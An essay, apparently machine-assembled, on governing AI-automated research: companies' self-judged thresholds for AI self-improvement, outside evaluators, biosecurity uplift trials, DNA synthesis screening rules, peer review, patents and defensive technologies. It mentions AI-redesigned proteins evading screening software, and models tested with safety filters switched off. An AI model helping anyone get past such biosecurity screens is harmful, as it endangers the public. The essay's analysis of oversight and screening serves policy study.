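A company that sets its own threshold usually also decides whether it has crossed that threshold. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to be over the threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. Once a review starts, the process is better than self-assessment because the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements.

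OpenAI's threshold has attracted similar criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for every tracked danger except self-improvement. It also argues that OpenAI never defined a "generational" improvement precisely enough for anyone to measure one.

According to the same critique, the threshold would trigger too late. Seven months at five times the normal pace amount to almost three years of progress, and OpenAI might still be waiting to see whether the acceleration would last. OpenAI's alternative test, an agent better than human research scientists, could be met sooner. Anthropic requires only a doubling, and can act when it expects one, before observing it. But an expectation is easier to dispute than a measurement, especially when acting on it would cost the company money.

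The critique proposes that companies stop when a test run by an independent body shows that AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This rule would be clearer, but the body would need a set of these tasks and reliable data on how long people take to do them. A model might also pass the test but be poor at choosing research questions, or fail it but still speed up research greatly.

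Gradual progress makes any single threshold hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but said that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. By August, Claude was leading a quarter of the company's AI research by Anthropic's own index, and no single model was responsible for the change.

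Several smaller thresholds would suit gradual change better. For example, when agents lead a tenth of a company's research, the company might start recording everything they do, and when they lead half, it might require outside approval for large internal projects. Anthropic's policy states that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. The measures that Chan and colleagues propose could supply the figures if companies defined them the same way and published them regularly.

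Outside evaluators can check figures that a company would rather not publish. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic similar to that of employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the one in Anthropic's system cards, which suggests METR was not simply repeating the company's view. But METR's estimate also counted unreleased models. thezvi thinks companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

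Evaluators also need someone who can act on what they find. Under the voluntary arrangement, they can report that a company has broken its promises, but the company decides whether to stop. Competitors may not stop either. In September, a Google manager said the company was seeing early signs of self-improving AI. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November.

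Amodei's proposed law would let the government block models it considered unsafe. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, will take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him.

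## Governing what automated research discovers

Even with a speed limit on AI research, people would still have to check the viruses, theorems and drugs that automated research produces, decide who may use them and occasionally restrict them. This work doesn't speed up just because research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of Pfizer's covid vaccine. American regulators met to consider emergency approval almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice of such a meeting. The paper compares a tenfold speed-up in technology to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

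### Dangerous discoveries

Biology is the field where reacting slowly could lead to the most deaths. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect bacteria and may lead to new treatments, but the fear is that similar methods could eventually help someone design a virus that spreads among people.

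An attacker would also have to make the virus, which takes laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI can supply that skill. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory methods or told them which materials they needed.

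Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide (0.24 to 2.62), so the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group found AI less helpful at the end than in the second week. The trial probably rules out a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but a modest one is quite likely.

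Homeland Security News Wire summarises a later analysis of the novices' conversations with the models by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The novices may therefore have failed partly because of bad advice, and not only because handling cells is hard to learn by reading. That makes the result less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than a novice can acquire manual skill. A self-driving laboratory would not need the novice to have that skill. The trial measured how much AI helps a person at a bench, so it can't show what someone could do by sending instructions to robots.

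AI companies have to judge newer models without running a trial like this for each one. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons and depends largely on whether the model could stand in for scarce experts. In its summary of the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, as a precaution, but not CB-2.

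Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice. The safety these faults provide would not last, because they also make the model a poor scientist, and any system that qualified as PASTA would by definition have overcome them.

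The judgement is also getting harder. Anthropic's June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, called the finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, says Anthropic had apparently not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May. It urges the company to develop new ones with third parties, test more people and commission independent risk assessments. The company that wants to sell the model still decides whether it is too dangerous, as with the thresholds for AI research.

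Anthropic restricts its strongest models more than their classification requires. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the public version, blocks some biology work that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Mythos is available only through programmes for trusted users. This lets some biologists keep a useful tool, but it makes a company responsible for deciding which biologists to trust.

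Governments can also forbid research outright. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, described the principles of a July policy on high-risk biology. One is that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, and another is that scientists, institutions and funders are accountable for assessing the risks. A ban works best when somebody knows what an experiment involves before it begins. An agent that chooses each experiment based on the results of the last could reach a forbidden subject partway through a permitted project, so the laboratory would have to check every experiment.

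### Screening orders for DNA

Knowledge is hard to contain once anyone can copy it, but a design for a virus is harmless until someone makes the virus. Most biologists who need a stretch of DNA order it from a company, which can check what the sequence does and who is ordering it. This check would work equally well whether a person or a machine designed the sequence.

For a long time, such screening was mostly voluntary in the United States. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the government made it a condition of federal research funding in April 2024, and that an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the scheme. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that it was 15 months late and does not take full effect until October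 2027. That is 29 months after the order. If technology advanced ten times as fast, about 24 years of progress at today's pace would happen in that time.

The new policy is much stricter. Anyone who receives federal money for life science must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

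For self-driving laboratories, the most relevant part of the rule covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. A synthesiser must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. An AI agent using a synthesiser would face the same check as a customer ordering DNA by post. But the rule applies only to American laboratories with federal money, so it would not cover AutoDNA, the Shanghai system that built its own DNA strands.

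Laboratories that rely on private money may still buy from anyone. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter calling for compulsory screening, signed by DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Companies that already screen would benefit from a law that made their rivals pay for it too, but that is no reason to think the law is bad.

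*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes scientists who mostly welcome the November policy but doubt that it goes far enough. Drew Endy of Stanford says that NIST has much to do in little time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that the policy does not apply abroad and does not cover other ways of making a dangerous pathogen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) partly answers the first objection. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty, and Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

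The software that screens DNA orders also has to be updated as AI improves. Most of it compares orders with known pathogens and toxins, so it can miss a sequence that behaves like one of them but looks different. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past it. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared. The system ought to work this way, but it depends on well-intentioned researchers finding the gap first.

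A US standard for screening DNA sequences by what they do, rather than what they resemble, was due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported 11 days before the deadline that suppliers were still waiting for the promised guidance. The November policy has since made NIST responsible for deciding which sequences count as dangerous.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Some suppliers would still let a dangerous order through, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies that keep attackers from learning which suppliers these are.

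### Who checks the papers

Most discoveries are harmless, but a wrong one can waste years if other scientists rely on it. Journals and conferences ask a few experts to look for errors, and the number of experts grows about as slowly as the number of researchers. The 936 papers that agents wrote in 12 weeks would need three reviews each at an ordinary conference. If each review took five hours, reviewing them all would take one person about seven working years.

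The machine-learning conference ICLR had just over 7,000 submissions in 2024 and more than 19,000 for its 2026 meeting. Some reviewers have responded by having AI write their reviews. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, had classed 21% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. Pangram has an interest in finding such text, and detectors make mistakes, but even half that share would mean thousands of reviews.

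Most publishers now let people use AI but hold them responsible for the result. *Nature* and *Science* do not accept an AI as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for what they submitted. ICML, another leading conference, had some reviewers agree not to use AI. In March 2026 it rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors included a reviewer who had broken that agreement.

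arXiv, the main site for preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, also holds human authors responsible for everything in a paper. In October 2025 its computing section stopped taking surveys of the literature and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. Language models had made such papers very easy to produce, and volunteer moderators could not keep up.

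Requiring a person to answer for every paper works while people write most of them. If one scientist supervised agents that produced a paper a day, she could not check every paper she signed. The rule would then either limit science to what people can read or become a formality. Machines could help review papers, though The AI Scientist's automated reviewer was much more lenient than human reviewers. A journal would do better to require evidence that a program can verify, such as code that reproduces the results or a formal proof. Reviewers would then have less to check, but would still need to judge whether the result mattered.

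### Whether anyone understands the results

Even when a result is correct, people may overestimate how well they understand it. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned in *Nature* in 2024 that scientists could produce more while understanding less. They describe several illusions that may affect scientists who use AI. A scientist may mistake a model's accurate prediction for her own understanding of why something happens. She may think she is considering every possible hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI can test. She may also treat the AI as neutral, although its training data reflect particular people's choices.

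Messeri and Crockett argue from the psychology of knowledge and do not measure how often AI misleads scientists in these ways. AI papers tend to cover fewer subjects, which fits the second illusion, but scientists may know that they are choosing convenient problems.

One can reply that no scientist understands everything she relies on. A biologist trusts a microscope without being able to derive the optics, and a physicist trusts a colleague's statistics. Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when a computer checked too many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem for anyone to follow by hand. Some refused to call it a proof, but others eventually verified it with a formal proof checker. AI might also explain its results to people better than most scientists do.

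These replies are reasonable for results that work. Understanding matters most when something goes wrong, as when chemists had to work out why Molecule.one's first round of experiments failed. If machines could make that diagnosis too, people might lose little in practice by not understanding the chemistry, though they would still find it harder to tell when the machines were mistaken or to decide whether a discovery was safe to use.

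### Authors and inventors

Journals refuse to name machines as authors because authors must answer for their work. Patent law bars them from being named as inventors because of how the statute is worded. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because American patent law requires an inventor to be a human being. The British Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

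That left open what happens when people and AI invent something together. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office advised that a person had to contribute significantly to the invention, and borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether colleagues are joint inventors. It withdrew that advice in November 2025. Its new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the usual test of whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

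Identifying the inventor is simple enough if a chemist has an idea and asks an AI to work out the details. It is harder when the idea comes from the AI, as it did when GPT-5.4 proposed the oxidant in Molecule.one's June project. A chemist who only recognised that the suggestion worked might struggle to claim that she conceived it. If no person conceived it, there would be no inventor and no valid patent. The company would then have a reason to keep the discovery secret or to exaggerate its staff's contribution.

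Patents exist partly to repay the cost of research, so discoveries that cost less to make may need less protection. But even if a machine finds a drug in an afternoon, somebody still has to pay for years of trials, and competitors could copy the drug afterwards. American law already protects new drugs from generic copies for a few years, whether or not they have a patent. Lawmakers could extend this protection to reward testing without having to decide who had the idea.

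There is already a dispute over who deserves credit for discovering an enzyme system. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover it, Reuters reported. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be partly true, because a model can add something useful to work that people have nearly finished. But how strongly the case supports the claim that AI can make discoveries depends on how much Claude added.

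To settle that, outsiders would need to see what the scientists gave the model, what it produced in response and what they already knew, because the final result doesn't show this. Scientists usually keep dated notebooks, partly for such disputes, and a laboratory that uses AI could keep its conversations with the model in the same way. Journals could then ask for them, as many already ask for data. Otherwise, the lab that built the model would hold much of the evidence in a dispute it is part of.

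### Who chooses what the machines study

Whoever controls automated research systems also influences what gets discovered. In November 2025 the American government launched the Genesis Mission, which is building AI platforms to test scientific hypotheses and automate experiments, using data and computers from the national laboratories. The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, hopes to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. It will be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded, because no one can yet measure research productivity well.

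China has a similar programme, which it expanded after the American announcement. In April the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne, a platform of scientific data, AI agents and computing power that is available to hundreds of universities and laboratories, Mint reports. A researcher at the University of Hong Kong who uses it says he has seen nothing like it in the United States, though Chinese scientific models still tend to lag behind American ones. If a government wants many people to benefit from automated research, giving hundreds of institutions the same tools may matter more than having the best model.

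American and Chinese automated laboratories also differ in what they look for. American ones received about $1 billion of venture capital last year, mainly for start-ups with speculative aims such as room-temperature superconductors. Chinese ones prefer research that will soon make money. XtalPi, a drug-discovery company in Shenzhen, is working with the solar manufacturer JinkoSolar on a facility to test 1,000 prototype solar cells a day. A human researcher might make one or two. The less ambitious research may be no less important, because many modest improvements to solar cells could be worth more to an economy than a superconductor that never works.

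Access does not follow national borders closely. XtalPi works for 17 of the world's 20 largest drug companies, so Western patients may benefit from Chinese robots. The sharper divide may be between people who can pay for research and people who can't. The foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, an essay collection from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think-tank, cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, could save about 3.6 million lives a year. None of them is likely to arrive within five years. Cheaper research would help, but someone would still have to direct the machines towards diseases whose victims are poor.

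### Protective technologies first

IFP wants governments to speed up defensive technologies as well as beneficial ones, so that protection arrives before the danger. It argues that the order of discoveries can matter as much as the discoveries themselves. Software that exploits security holes does far less damage if software that repairs them arrives first.

How well defenders can keep up with attackers depends on the field. In computer security, both sides can use the same capabilities, and defenders can distribute fixes quickly. In biology, the attacker may have the advantage, because a virus can spread faster than anyone can make and deliver a vaccine. The Institute for Progress (IFP) therefore supports DNA screening as well as better vaccines and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the air. Automated research could widen the attacker's lead, because it speeds up design much more than the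 safety trials that only defenders need to run.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will protect people. IFP itself gives examples of how poorly people predict technology. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw that semiconductors would advance automation and that climate change would be a danger, but he also expected cheap nuclear energy to become widespread. The chips that train today's AI descend from hardware for video games. The history of messenger RNA, the basis of two of the main covid vaccines, also supports the objection. Funders repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó's work on it in the 1990s, and a committee choosing protective technologies then might well have left it out.

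A technology can also both protect people and endanger them. The AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria might help patients whose infections no longer respond to antibiotics, but people also learned from the work how to design viruses.

The objection is much stronger against choosing among early ideas than against speeding up products whose purpose is already clear. In 2020, it took no unusual foresight to see that a covid vaccine would be protective. The American government paid for development and manufacturing together, and the vaccine took nine months, which IFP estimates was more than ten times the normal speed. Sewage sensors that detect many kinds of pathogen, or a stockpile of good masks, would be useful against a virus that nobody has yet imagined.

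Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' money is welcome, but a lab that depends on them for much of its budget may find it awkward to report that their models are dangerous.

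Because running trials and building factories takes a long time, much of this spending has to come before anyone knows what the threat will be. Governments could arrange trial sites, agree on how to test a new vaccine and keep spare manufacturing capacity ready. If AI could then design a vaccine in a day, the number of months before anyone received it would depend on these preparations.
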